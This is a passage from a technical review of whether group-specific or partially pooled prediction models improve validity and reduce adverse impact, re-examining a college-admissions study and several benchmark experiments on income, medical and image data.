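In this formula, σ_g now measures how much the group's own sample size matters, τ_g measures how much the total sample size matters, and δ_g is the error that remains with unlimited data. Separate models lose the benefit of a larger total sample because they don't use other groups' records. In one image task, nearly all of the improvement came from a group's own examples. For book ratings, online course completion and income, the total number of people mattered more. The individual estimates indicate a pattern but are too imprecise to provide a rule for choosing sample sizes. Rolf and colleagues also found that errors for groups with a very small share of the data could rise more sharply when the model received group membership as an input.

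Sampling error can affect even the choice among models that are already trained. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020), choosing the model that seemed best for each ethnic group worked poorly for a small Hispanic group, probably because the model that seemed best for a small group often did so by chance. Separate selection became competitive with choosing one model for everyone once the Hispanic group exceeded 20% of the data.

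### Partial pooling

Partial pooling gives each group its own coefficients but pulls them toward common ones. The model has the same form as one with all interactions, but the fitting procedure charges a price for departing from the common slopes. One version minimizes

Σ_i (y_i − ŷ_i)² + λ Σ_g ‖s_g‖²,

where s_g is again the difference between group g's slopes and the common ones, and ‖s_g‖² is the sum of its squares. With λ at zero, the result is the same as separate models. With a very large λ, the slopes become equal and only the group constants remain.

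For a single slope, the best compromise is often a weighted average:

slope used for g = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × common slope, with w = τ²/(τ² + v_g).

Here τ² is the variance of the true slopes across groups and v_g is the sampling variance of the group's own estimate. Suppose the true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the noise variance is 0.75, as before. A group's own estimate then gets a weight of 0.4 if the group has 50 members and 0.87 if it has 500. Two groups are too few to estimate τ² well, so an employer would normally choose the strength of the pull by testing predictions on people whose data weren't used to fit the model.

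With partial pooling, a group with no data receives the common estimate. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) recommends the method partly because some geographic areas contain few or no members of a racial group.

Craig and colleagues use the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. They first fit one model to everyone, then subtract a share 1 − α of its prediction and fit a model for each group to what remains. Setting α to 1 gives separate models, while setting it to 0 gives nearly the pooled model. They tested this on 714 patients with three kinds of cancer, using gene activity to predict how long each patient would stay free of disease. The table gives the share of comparable patient pairs that each model ordered correctly, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

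| Cancer | Patients | Pooled | Separate | Partially pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic | 72 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Prostate | 384 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Stomach | 258 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Partial pooling did at least as well as either alternative for every cancer. But the large gain for pancreatic cancer is weak evidence, because the test set held a fifth of the patients, only about 14 of whom had that disease. None of the methods worked for stomach cancer.

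*Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups* (Smolyak, Paulson and Bjarnadóttir, 2024) compared these approaches on simulated groups of 300 and 100 people, with 30 predictors and known coefficients. Ten predictors affected the outcome, and three of these had three times as much weight in the small group. A model with a group indicator predicted poorly for the small group because the indicator could not change the slopes. Separate models predicted well for the large group but worse for the small one. Two versions of partial pooling predicted best for the small group. One was the paper's own method, which sets a separate penalty for each group.

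As Smolyak and colleagues increased the number of coefficients that differed between groups, separate models came to perform as well as their method, because the large group's data became less useful for modelling the small group. When the coefficients were equal, all the methods performed similarly. Smolyak and colleagues therefore consider partial pooling unnecessary when groups are very similar, very different or all large.

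### Intersecting groups and people whose group is unknown

Data become scarce quickly when an employer considers several attributes at once. Two sexes, five racial groups and three age bands make 30 combinations, so a workforce of 3,000 has an average of 100 people in each. Some combinations can be much smaller. If a racial group makes up 3% of the workforce, half of its members are women and a fifth of those women are in the oldest band, that combination has nine people. A separate model for them with ten predictors would have more coefficients than people. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024) notes that some fairness research now considers such combinations, whose number multiplies with each added attribute.

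Adding a constant for each sex, age group and racial group, instead of for each combination of them, reduces the number of extra constants from 29 to seven. But this assumes that the difference between women and men is the same at every age and in every racial group. A similar assumption, if wrong, could explain why the medical model described earlier harmed some groups. Partial pooling can relax the assumption by letting each combination differ from the sum of the separate constants, but only as far as the data support.

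An employer would also struggle to detect such harm. *When Personalization Harms Performance* gives conditions for checking that every group benefits. They require training only one additional model, but the comparison needs enough test cases from each group. With 25 people, an estimated error rate of 20% has a standard error of eight percentage points. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) makes such estimates more stable by also using data from other groups that share an attribute, such as the same age band.

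Wang and colleagues suggest letting people who belong to more than one group choose between the models. For people who don't state their group, the employer can use the pooled model or average the predictions they would get as members of each group, weighted by the probability of each group given the predictors. With unlimited data, the weighted average gives the best prediction possible without knowing the group, provided that people who withhold their group are otherwise like those who state it.

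That condition may fail in hiring, because applicants who expect a lower score from their own group's model would have a reason to leave the question blank. Those who don't state their group would then come disproportionately from the groups that the group-aware model scores lower.

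## A re-analysis of college records: the study behind the claim

The review that credits group-aware models with raising validity and reducing adverse impact cites one study as evidence, *Algorithmic Fairness* by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018). This short economics paper combines a theorem about admissions with a re-analysis of college records. It argues against hiding race from prediction models and concludes that including it "can increase both equity and efficiency". The records support this conclusion for a college that sets different cutoffs for Black and white applicants, but they are much weaker evidence about an employer that has to use one cutoff for everyone.

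### The theorem

Suppose a college has a fixed number of places and wants students who will earn good grades. At any given level of grades, it would rather admit more minority students. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the college should predict grades as accurately as it can from everything it knows, including race, and rank the applicants within each group by that prediction. Its preference for minority students should affect only how many applicants it admits from each group. They write that "A preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator", meaning the method that produces the predictions. Many computer scientists would instead build the preference into the model, for instance by training it to give both groups similar predictions.

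In outline, the proof compares classes with the same number of minority students. Suppose the college admits one minority applicant and rejects another with higher predicted grades. Swapping the two raises the expected grades of the class without changing its composition. The best class with that composition can't be improved by such a swap, so it must consist of the applicants with the highest predicted grades in each group. The college can find the best class for every possible number of minority students, and its preference for diversity matters only when it chooses among those classes.

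The same four researchers derive a similar rule in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020). There, a planner gives the outcomes of each group g a weight ψ_g and admits a person if

ψ_g · E[Y|X,G] > κ,

where κ is the value that fills the available places. Dividing by ψ_g gives a cutoff of κ/ψ_g for each group. If κ is a grade point average (GPA) of 3.0 and the planner counts minority students' grades 1.25 times as much as others', the cutoff is 3.0 for the majority and 2.4 for the minority. The order within each group stays the same, because the weight multiplies all of a group's predictions by the same number.

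Both versions let the planner set a different cutoff for each group, so neither implies that a group-aware model admits more minority applicants than a blind one when both use a single cutoff. If the law requires a single cutoff, the planner's preferences can affect which model to choose. In the earlier example, the blind model overpredicted group B, so a planner who cared about B's selection rate might reasonably keep it.

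### The records and the three models

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), which three of the four researchers wrote with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, gives a fuller account of the data. The data come from the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988, in which the US Department of Education followed a nationally representative sample of eighth-graders until 2000, when they were in their mid-twenties. The researchers kept only the students who took part in the 2000 survey and had attended a four-year college. To simplify the comparison, they used only the 4,274 non-Hispanic white students and the 469 Black students.

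The outcome was a college GPA below 2.75, which 17.8% of the white students and 30.5% of the Black students had. The predictors were from high school, including course grades and scores on the survey's own tests in four subjects. The public version of the data has no scores from the SAT or ACT, the usual admissions tests. Black students averaged 49.5 on the mathematics test and white students 57.1, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

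The researchers compared three linear probability models, which are ordinary regressions where the outcome is 1 for a GPA below 2.75 and 0 otherwise, so each prediction estimates the risk of low grades. The race-aware model included race as a predictor, and the race-blind model did not. For the third, "race-orthogonalized" model, the researchers first adjusted the predictors so that Black and white students had the same average on each. This model is also group-aware, because the adjustment depends on each applicant's race.

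### What the main figure shows

The researchers simulated a college that admits half of the students in the sample. For each of the three models, they ranked Black and white students separately by predicted risk, admitted a certain number of the lowest-risk Black students, and filled the remaining places with the lowest-risk white students. They varied that number to plot the share of the class with a low GPA against the Black share of the class. All three curves sloped upward, so when the college admitted more Black students, a larger share of the class had low GPAs, but the race-aware model had the most favorable curve.

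They illustrate the difference with a college that is willing to have 14% of its class earn a low GPA, compared with about 19% if it admitted students at random. Its class could be 7% Black with the race-blind model, 11% with the orthogonalized model and 19% with the race-aware model.

The table shows these results as selection rates, calculated from the sample sizes and a class of about 2,370. The calculation assumes that the researchers counted every student equally. If they used survey weights, the rates would differ.

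| Model, with separate cutoffs | Black share of class | Black students admitted | White students admitted | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | 7% | 35% | 52% | 0.69, Black students lower |
| Race-orthogonalized | 11% | 56% | 49% | 0.89, white students lower |
| Race-aware | 19% | 96% | 45% | 0.47, white students lower |

Black students make up 9.9% of the sample, so equal selection rates would give a class that is 9.9% Black. The race-aware class is far above that share. It includes nearly every Black student in the sample, and the selection rates show adverse impact against white students under the four-fifths rule. An employer trying to pass the rule would choose a point much earlier on the curve.

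The jump from 7% to 19% also makes the improvement in prediction look larger than it is. For a class to be 19% Black, any model has to admit all but about 18 of the 469 Black students. Ranking them better can therefore prevent at most about 18 low GPAs, or about 0.8% of the class. Any further gain would have to come from ranking white students differently.

Comparing the three models helps locate the source of the gain. In linear regression, the orthogonalized model gives each predictor the same weight as a model that uses the original predictors plus a race indicator. The two models' predictions differ only by a constant for each group, which doesn't matter when each group has its own cutoff. Adding only a race indicator would therefore produce the same class as the orthogonalized model, one that is 11% Black. If the race-aware model used the same predictors, the remaining increase to 19%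 must come from letting the predictors' weights differ by race. So the study's largest effect depends on slope differences, which personnel psychologists have traditionally considered rare in employment.

### What a single cutoff would do

The researchers changed both the model and the cutoffs, so readers can't tell from the 19% what the race-aware model would do with one cutoff for everyone. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* plots the single-cutoff results as three points on its figure but gives numbers only for the separate cutoffs.

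The averages still allow a rough estimate of Black students' share of the admitted class. A linear regression that includes race reproduces each group's average outcome in the data used to fit it, so the race-aware model's predicted risk averages 30.5% for Black students and 17.8% for white students. If a single cutoff admitted the half of the sample with the lowest predicted risk, probably fewer than half of the Black students would be admitted. Their share of the class would then be below 9.9%, at most about half of the 19% in the headline comparison.

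The orthogonalized model gives both groups the same average prediction. With one cutoff, it should admit about half of each group, so the class should be close to 9.9% Black. It would therefore probably admit more Black students than the race-aware model, although it admits fewer under separate cutoffs. The averages don't show how the race-aware model would compare with the blind one. By the sign rule, that depends on whether the blind model overestimates or underestimates the grades of Black students near the cutoff.

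Gándara and colleagues studied models of student success in *Inside the Black Box* (2023). The American Educational Research Association's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* reports their warning that colleges using such models for admissions might reject minority students if earlier students of the same race were less successful. The question is now mostly theoretical for American colleges, since the Supreme Court ended affirmative action in admissions in 2023. ACT (2025), which runs one of the two main admissions tests, has since studied how to predict first-year grades without using race.

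### How the blind model misranks Black students

The researchers explain the race-aware model's advantage with a heat map of the Black students alone. They divided these students into ten equal groups by predicted risk, once with the race-blind model and once with the race-aware model. Students whom both models place in the same tenth lie on the diagonal, but many students lie off it. Some are in the second-riskiest tenth according to the race-blind model but in the safest tenth according to the race-aware one. A college using the race-blind model would reject these students and admit other Black students who are likely to do worse.

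The researchers attribute this to differences in how high-school records relate to college grades. They illustrate it with a hypothetical firm that predicts future sales from past sales and managers' ratings. The ratings help predict men's sales, but managers give every woman the lowest possible rating. A blind model uses the ratings for everyone and underpredicts women's sales, while a model that includes sex can learn to ignore the ratings for women. Including sex corrects the error only because the bias is in the ratings, which are a predictor, and not in the sales figures, which are the outcome.

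The heat map ranks Black students only against each other, so it can't show whether they move up or down as a group relative to white students. It would look the same if the race-aware model raised all of their predicted risks by ten percentage points.

Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance. Each tenth contains only about 47 students, and about 143 of the 469 Black students had a low GPA. If the race-aware model estimates 20 separate weights for Black students, sampling error would add about 0.008 to their squared error, by the formula used earlier. A model that explained 10% of the variation in their outcomes would reduce squared error by only 0.021, so sampling error would cancel more than a third of that reduction. Sampling error would also move students off the diagonal even if the true relations were the same for both races.

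Testing the models on new students would show how much of the advantage is real, because a model with more weights nearly always looks better than it is when tested on the students used to fit it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* calls this kind of validation "critically important" but does not mention it in its account of the admissions results. The researchers call the race-aware model's ranking accurate, but the heat map shows only that the two models disagree.

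A later cohort offers some indirect support. Using a national survey that began in 2002, Gándara and colleagues found that models with commonly used predictors were less accurate for racially minoritized students. Common techniques for reducing bias generally did not eliminate the disparities. This pattern could arise because the predictors relate to success differently across groups, but noisier outcomes or smaller samples could also cause it.

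### Who is in the data, and what grades measure

The simulated applicants had all attended a four-year college somewhere, so the data include no college grades for people whom colleges rejected or who never applied. A real admissions model would have to score many such people. Employers face the same problem, because they see job performance only for the people they hired.

This can bias a model in either direction. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* describes a hypothetical manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they interview badly. If interviews predict performance but aren't in the data, a model trained on the people hired will underestimate other women with the same résumés. If the manager instead demands better interviews from women than from men, the model will overestimate them. In *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020),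 Rambachan and colleagues give a similar example from the courts. Judges who are stricter with Black defendants release only the safest of them, so a model trained on released defendants will learn that Black defendants are relatively low-risk.

By the same logic, if colleges gave Black applicants an advantage on qualities missing from the survey, such as essays, Black students would look less promising at the same test scores. A race-aware model would then learn partly from past admissions policies, and more data of the same kind would not correct this.

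The outcome, a GPA of at least 2.75, can mean different things at different colleges or in different subjects, and the sample combines students from many colleges. Discrimination on campus can also lower grades. The racial gap is 12.7 percentage points for a GPA of at least 2.75, 17.3 points for a GPA of at least 3.25 and 16.5 points for completing a bachelor's degree by 2000, so the race-aware model's advantage might change with a different definition of success.

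### The reply on biased outcomes

In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes measured with bias. They distinguish the outcome the planner cares about, such as productivity, from the one in the data, such as performance reviews. The planner should still use group membership to predict the reviews as accurately as possible, then convert each prediction into an estimate of productivity based on its beliefs about the bias, and apply its group-specific cutoffs. It should ignore the data only if it believes the reviews contain no information about productivity.

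In the earlier example of supervisors who rate every woman five points too low, an employer who knows about the penalty could add five points to women's predictions. But the employer can't learn the size of the penalty from the ratings. If supervisors penalize only some women, such as mothers, and the employer doesn't know this, adding five points to every woman's prediction would still leave mothers ranked too low among women. An employer can use the theorem to decide how to act on its beliefs about bias, but not to check whether those beliefs are correct.

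*An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* acknowledges that its results are "limited by their assumptions". It cites an algorithm for choosing patients for extra care that predicted medical costs instead of health and produced large racial disparities. Cost may have been just a convenient substitute for health, or hospitals and insurers may have wanted to predict cost. In the second case, they and the public disagree about the goal, and better predictions of cost won't settle that disagreement.

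### The extension to regulating algorithms

The theorem describes a planner who makes the decisions and wants to help the disadvantaged group. Rambachan and colleagues also study a government that regulates private employers, some of whom prefer not to hire members of that group. The government can't tell which employers these are, and it can only decide which characteristics employers may use. Each additional characteristic can make hiring more accurate, but a discriminating employer can also use it as a proxy for group membership. When people make the hiring decisions, some discrimination survives even under the best rules.

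The result changes if employers use algorithms and have to disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule. The government can then see which characteristics predict productivity and allow only those. In the model, discriminating employers then make the same decisions as the others, and discrimination falls to zero. Rambachan and colleagues show in the first version of the paper that if employers disclosed only the decision rule, the government would be no better off than without algorithms, because it couldn't tell whether an employer used a characteristic to predict productivity or to exclude people.

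The model assumes that everyone agrees on the outcome, that the government can enforce its rules and that there are enough data to learn the true relations. It also assumes that regulators can understand everything employers disclose. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies regulators who can learn only part of a complex model. It finds that audits can still help, but that the benefit depends on how the regulator designs them.

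The model assumes that the groups have the same average productivity once the other predictive characteristics are known, so there is no aggregation bias to correct. The best policy in the first version therefore bans the use of group membership and allows every other predictive characteristic. The regulation result is not an argument that employers should be free to use race or sex.

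## Controlled experiments on benchmark datasets

Researchers have tested group-aware models mostly on public datasets, by fitting them and a group-blind model to the same records and comparing their errors. Separate models often predicted better on average but regularly predicted worse for at least one group. Nearly all of the experiments measured only prediction errors, so they provide evidence about validity but not about adverse impact. Only one team, working on four public policy problems, also compared how often the models picked the right people from each group, and it found that group-specific models with a single cutoff did not help.

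### Decoupled classifiers

Much of this work builds on a procedure that Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning*. The procedure divides the records by group and fits several classifiers within each group, each accepting a different number of people. It then tries every combination of one classifier per group and keeps the combination with the lowest joint loss, which scores the decisions about all groups together. With 100 people in each of two groups, there are at most 101 × 101 = 10,201 combinations.

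The user chooses the joint loss. One example is

joint loss = λ × (share of wrong decisions) + ((1 − λ)/n) × Σ_k |a_k − ā|,

where n is the number of people, a_k is the number accepted from group k and ā is the average number accepted per group. With λ at 1, only accuracy counts. With λ at 0, the best result accepts equally many people from every group.

The procedure is certain to find the best combination only if making more errors in a group, while accepting the same number of people from each group, never lowers the joint loss. Some plausible losses fail this condition. One example is (1 − λ)(e_A + e_B) + λ|e_A − e_B|, where e_A and e_B are the groups' error rates. With λ = 0.8, error rates of 10% and 30% give a loss of 0.24. Raising the better group's error rate to 30% halves the loss to 0.12, even though neither group's error rate falls. Dwork and colleagues show that this can happen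 whenever λ is above one half.

The procedure also decides how many people to accept from each group, so it combines separate models with group-specific cutoffs. A fall in adverse impact could therefore come from the cutoffs alone, as it could in Kleinberg and colleagues' college study.

Dwork and colleagues expected small groups to lose from splitting the data, so they added a form of transfer learning, which means using data from one setting to improve a model for another. The model for one group also learns from everyone else's records, but at a reduced weight θ. Setting θ to 0 gives fully separate models, and setting it to 1 counts all records equally. In their worst-case analysis, other groups' records stop being useful once a group has at least

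(2/Δ²) × ln(2M/δ)

people. Here M is the number of candidate classifiers, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and Δ limits how much one classifier's advantage over another can differ between groups. With a million candidates, a δ of 5% and a Δ of ten percentage points, a group needs about 3,500 people.

They tested the procedure on public datasets, giving the number as 47 in one place and 45 in another. They had no protected attributes to work with, so they split each dataset by its first two-valued feature with at least 100 people or items in each group. This feature was sex in a few datasets, but in one it was the top-left square of a game board. They compared linear regression without group information, linear regression with a group indicator, and separate linear regressions for each group, with θ chosen by testing on held-out data.

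Dwork and colleagues plotted their results without counting the wins, but they report that their procedure improved predictions on many datasets and worsened them much less often. Transfer learning mattered a great deal, because without it the single regression with a group indicator clearly beat separate regressions on a number of datasets. All the models were linear, which, as noted earlier, can overstate the gain from separate models. The joint loss in this experiment was the average of the two groups' squared errors, and the researchers did not report how many people each model would accept.

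A smaller test used 506 pictures of people in suits, 44 of them women, and 1,295 pictures of people without suits. A single classifier and separate classifiers for men and women were both 94.5% accurate. The two approaches agreed on eight of the ten women they ranked most likely to be wearing a suit. One of the two chosen only by the single classifier was wearing a tuxedo, which is more typical of men. The researchers call this example anecdotal, but it illustrates how separate models can change how people are ranked within a group without changing accuracy.

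### When the relation is reversed

Separate models help most when the same value of a predictor predicts opposite outcomes in two groups. *Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) gives an example with 200 people and one yes-or-no predictor, x.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 people, all negative | 50 people, all positive |
| Group B | 50 people, all positive | 50 people, all negative |

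Computer scientists call this pattern XOR, for "exclusive or". The outcome is positive if x is 1 or the person belongs to B, but not both.

A group-blind model can do no better than guess. At each value of x, half of the people have a positive outcome, so any rule gets 100 of the 200 wrong. Now add a group indicator g, which is 0 for A and 1 for B, and accept everyone for whom

−0.5 + x + g > 0.

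This rule classifies everyone correctly except the 50 members of B with x = 1. No linear rule of this form can do better, because a straight line can't separate the positive corners of the table from the negative ones. Separate models classify all 200 people correctly, and so does a single model with an interaction term, which accepts everyone for whom −0.5 + x + g − 2xg > 0.

*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017), an earlier and longer version of Dwork and colleagues' paper, uses the same pattern to prove how much less accurate a shared model can be than separate ones. Any single linear regression has a mean squared error of at least 0.25 on these data, the same error as predicting 0.5 for everyone, while separate regressions have no error.

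The example also shows why we can't infer adverse impact from accuracy results. A blind rule that accepts everyone with x = 1 accepts half of each group and is right half of the time. Separate models also accept half of each group but are always right, so accuracy doubles while the adverse impact ratio stays at 1.0. The rule with the group indicator is right about 75% of people, but it accepts half of A and all of B, which gives a ratio of 0.5.

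Real relations are rarely reversed so completely, but a pooled model can also be much less accurate for one group when the groups are nearly equal in size. In another example from Ustun and colleagues, group A has 604 people and group B has 600, and the more common outcome at each combination of two predictors is reversed between the groups. Separate models have an error rate of 33% in both groups. The pooled model predicts the more common outcome in A at each of the four combinations, because A has one more person than B at each. Its error rate is 33% for A and 67% for B. Requiring the pooled model to be equally accurate for both groups would give an error rate of 50% for each.

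### Would each group choose its own model?

Ustun and colleagues argue that a model should use a person's sex or ethnicity only if doing so benefits the person's group. Each group's own model must be at least as accurate for new members of that group as the pooled model ("rationality") and as any other group's model ("envy-freeness"). If either condition fails, most members of some group would do better by not disclosing their group or by claiming to belong to another.

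Separate models that minimize the error rate directly always meet both conditions on the data used to fit them, but they can violate the conditions on new data. Ustun and colleagues therefore designed an adaptive procedure that splits the population only as far as the data support. It starts with the pooled model and splits by one attribute at a time, which might produce one model for young men, one for older men and one for all women. It then tests the sets of models on held-back data and discards any set that significantly violates a condition.

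The experiments used five datasets, with groups defined by combinations of attributes such as sex, immigrant status and marital status. The table compares a separate logistic regression for each group with the adaptive procedure. A violation is a statistically significant failure of either condition on test data. The gain is how much accuracy improved over a pooled model in the group that improved most.

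| Predicted outcome | Groups | Violations, separate | Violations, adaptive | Largest gain, separate | Largest gain, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 1 | 0 | 17.6 points | 10.0 points |
| Sleep apnea | 6 | 0 | 0 | 13.7 points | 30.8 points |
| Rearrest | 6 | 3 | 0 | 11.5 points | 2.2 points |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 point | 2.8 points |
| Violent crime | 6 | 0 | 0 | 13.6 points | 14.4 points |

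Separate models produced five violations across three of the datasets, out of 268 comparisons (inferred from the numbers of groups). But the test assumes that a group benefits unless the data show otherwise, so it would miss many harms to small groups.

Whether the adaptive procedure avoids violations also depends on how the researchers fitted the models. The version in the table, which minimizes the error rate directly, had no violations. When they paired the same procedure with logistic regression, it produced five, as many as separate models did, so splitting cautiously was not enough to prevent harm.

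The gains in the table are for the group that benefited most in each dataset. Ustun and colleagues note that overall error hardly varied between methods. Separate models could also widen gaps in accuracy between groups. In the sleep apnea data, they increased the largest gap by 12.5 percentage points, while the adaptive procedure reduced it by 6.8. Ustun and colleagues do not report selection rates.

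### Groups that lose from the use of their own attributes

In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun ran a broader test on six medical datasets. They compared a model without group attributes with three kinds of group-aware model: one with an indicator for each attribute, one with an indicator for each combination of attributes, and one made up of separate models for each combination. They held back a fifth of the patients for testing.

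The table gives the reduction in error on the held-back patients for logistic regression, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the group-aware model made more errors. The groups combine age with sex, except in the last dataset, where they combine age with HIV status.

| Dataset | Patients | Indicator for each attribute, everyone | Separate models, everyone | Separate models, best group | Separate models, worst group |
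|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 1,152 | −1.0 | 7.0 | 21.7 | −7.8 |
| Cardiac care, eICU records | 1,341 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 13.0 | −8.6 |
| Cardiac care, MIMIC records | 5,289 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Heart disease | 181 | −1.3 | 2.6 | 10.6 | −8.4 |
| Hospital mortality | 25,366 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 20.8 | −0.6 |
| Intensive-care severity score | 7,797 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.5 | −23.3 |

Separate models reduced overall error in five of the six datasets, which is the best support in these experiments for the claim about validity. But they also increased error for at least one group in five of the six. Adding indicators alone had little effect, raising overall error in four datasets and lowering it in one. The sleep apnea improvement mentioned earlier was measured on the patients used to fit the model. On new patients, the model with indicators had an error rate of 34.2%, one percentage point higher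 than the model without them.

The researchers report that indicators significantly reduced accuracy for at least one group in four of the six datasets, although their results table marks such groups in five. No method was reliably safe, and the best one depended on the dataset and the type of model. In the eICU records, replacing one kind of indicator with the other removed a harm to older men but created one for older women.

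Some of the results for individual groups are based on very few people. The heart disease test set has about 36 patients in four groups, or about nine per group, so one more mistake can raise a group's error rate by 11 points. The 8.4-point change for the worst group is no larger than the change one mistake could cause.

Another case study predicted deaths in intensive care from the records of 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury. Adding indicators for sex and race reduced overall error by 1.4 percentage points but increased it by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men who were neither Black nor white. Men in the second group would have received more accurate predictions if they had reported a different race. The model with indicators was wrong for 55.5% of Black women, and a separate model reduced their error by more than 30 points. For white men, the model with indicators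 was more accurate than a separate model.

The researchers therefore suggest choosing the most accurate of the three models for each group. They would need fresh data to confirm the choices. Their study covers error rates, the ranking of patients and the reliability of predicted risks, but not selection rates.

### Medical images and "demographic experts"

Newer experiments extend the comparison to neural networks. In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested separate models on skin lesion images, chest x-rays and eye scans for glaucoma. The models shared features, but each group had its own final layer.

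They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. A value of 50% is no better than chance. The table shows the results for all patients, averaged over three runs.

| Images, grouped by | Pooled | Separate final layers | Demographic experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, sex | 84.07 | 83.60 | 84.75 |
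| Skin lesions, age | 84.10 | 83.91 | 84.62 |
| Chest x-rays, sex | 82.28 | 82.27 | 82.60 |
| Chest x-rays, race | 82.28 | 82.32 | 82.44 |
| Glaucoma, sex | 81.60 | 84.44 | 82.31 |
| Glaucoma, race | 82.59 | 84.81 | 82.83 |

Separate final layers failed on the skin images, where the groups are unbalanced. In the age comparison, they also reduced the AUC of the worst-served group from 75.13 to 73.73. They worked well on the glaucoma scans, where the three racial groups are equally large and the sexes nearly so. Tan and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to this balance, but the datasets also differ in disease, image type and size, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

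The paper's own method, in the last column, trains the network to make the groups easier to tell apart. One part of the training rewards features from which a second network can identify the patient's group. Another part moves the features of patients with the same group and diagnosis towards a common center and away from the other centers. Each group then gets its own final layer, which is combined with these features to form the group's "demographic expert". The method uses held-out data to choose between the expert and the pooled model for each group.

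The experts beat the pooled model in all six medical comparisons and in four comparisons on photographs of faces. Separate final layers improved overall accuracy only once on the face photographs. But most of the experts' medical gains were below one point, and on the glaucoma scans the simpler separate layers did about two points better than the experts.

The final selection step can also give a group a less accurate model than the best one available. One version of the method selects for similar accuracy across groups as well as high accuracy. In one run on the glaucoma scans, it gave one group the pooled model, with an AUC of 82.02, although that group's expert reached 83.13. This reduced the gap between the groups from 0.95 to 0.15 points by making predictions less accurate for the better-served group. Tan and colleagues count this as avoiding harm because they compare each group's results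 only with those of the pooled model. Like the earlier studies, theirs does not report selection rates.

### How many people a test needs

All of these studies test whether every group benefits, but small test sets may make that impossible to establish. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on the average of two error probabilities that applies to any statistical test of this question. The first is the probability of declaring a benefit when some group gains nothing, and the second is the probability of missing a benefit that every group receives. Deciding by coin toss gives an average of 50%.

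For yes-or-no predictions and groups of equal size, keeping this average at or below v requires at least

m = ln(1 + 4d(1 − 2v)²) / ln(1 + ε²)

people per group, where d is the number of groups and ε is the smallest reduction in error worth detecting. Suppose an employer has two groups and accepts a v of 25%. To detect a gain of five percentage points, it needs about 440 people in each group. For a gain of one point, it needs about 11,000. With eight groups and a gain of five points, it needs 880 per group, or about 7,000 in all. With only 100 people in two groups, any test for a one-point gain has an average error above 40%.

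These numbers are worst cases because the formula allows for a group-aware and a group-blind model that disagree about every person. Two real models usually agree about most people. If they disagree about only a tenth, the 11,000 falls to about 1,100 by the same reasoning. Even so, few of the groups in the medical datasets above are likely to be that large once the researchers have set aside a fifth of the patients for testing.

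Cornelis and colleagues applied their analysis to 13,337 hospital patients in four groups, defined by age and whether they were white. Adding age and race to a model that predicted whether a patient would stay longer than three days reduced error by 0.6 points for older white patients and 0.4 for younger ones, but increased it by 0.3 points for older non-white patients and 2.2 for younger ones. They calculated that no test could reliably establish a benefit as small as 0.2 points for every group.

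When the model instead predicted the length of the stay, all four groups gained, and younger non-white patients gained most. The analysis found no such obstacle to testing here. Whether an attribute appeared to harm a group therefore depended on how the researchers defined the outcome. An employer would face the same problem in choosing between rating workers' performance and simply dividing them into good and poor.

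### Separate generators for synthetic data

Researchers have also used separate models per group to generate synthetic data, artificial records that resemble real ones and that an organization can share without releasing the originals. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) compares fitting one generator to everyone with fitting a separate one to each group. The group-wise version estimates each group's share of the population, fits a generator to that group's records alone and then samples from the generators in those proportions.

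Fitting a separate generator to each group involves the same trade-off as fitting separate prediction models. It can remove misfit, but each generator learns from fewer records. Privacy protection worsens this problem because it adds random noise to the statistics, and the same amount of noise distorts a small group's statistics more. Andrey and colleagues found that group-wise generators reduced the disparity between groups in some settings, but they present the approach as a simple baseline, not a general solution.

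"Disparate impact" here means that synthetic data are less useful for some groups than for others. A prediction model trained on perfectly faithful synthetic data would have the same adverse impact as one trained on the real records.

### Which people the models pick

*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) comes closest to testing the claim about adverse impact. It covers four programs that can help only a limited number of people or places, so each model selects those with the highest predicted need.

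| Program | Number picked | Groups compared by |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail, Kansas | 500 | Race |
| Housing safety inspections, San Jose | 500 | Median income |
| Support for students likely to leave school, El Salvador | 10,000 | Age relative to school grade |
| Help for school projects seeking donations, United States | 1,000 | Poverty level |

The researchers measured accuracy by precision, the share of the people the model picked who turned out to need help. For fairness, they compared the groups' recall, the share of people needing help whom it picked. In hiring, recall would be the share of potentially good workers who are hired.

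Recall is related to the selection rate but is not the same. For each group,

selection rate = recall × share needing help / precision.

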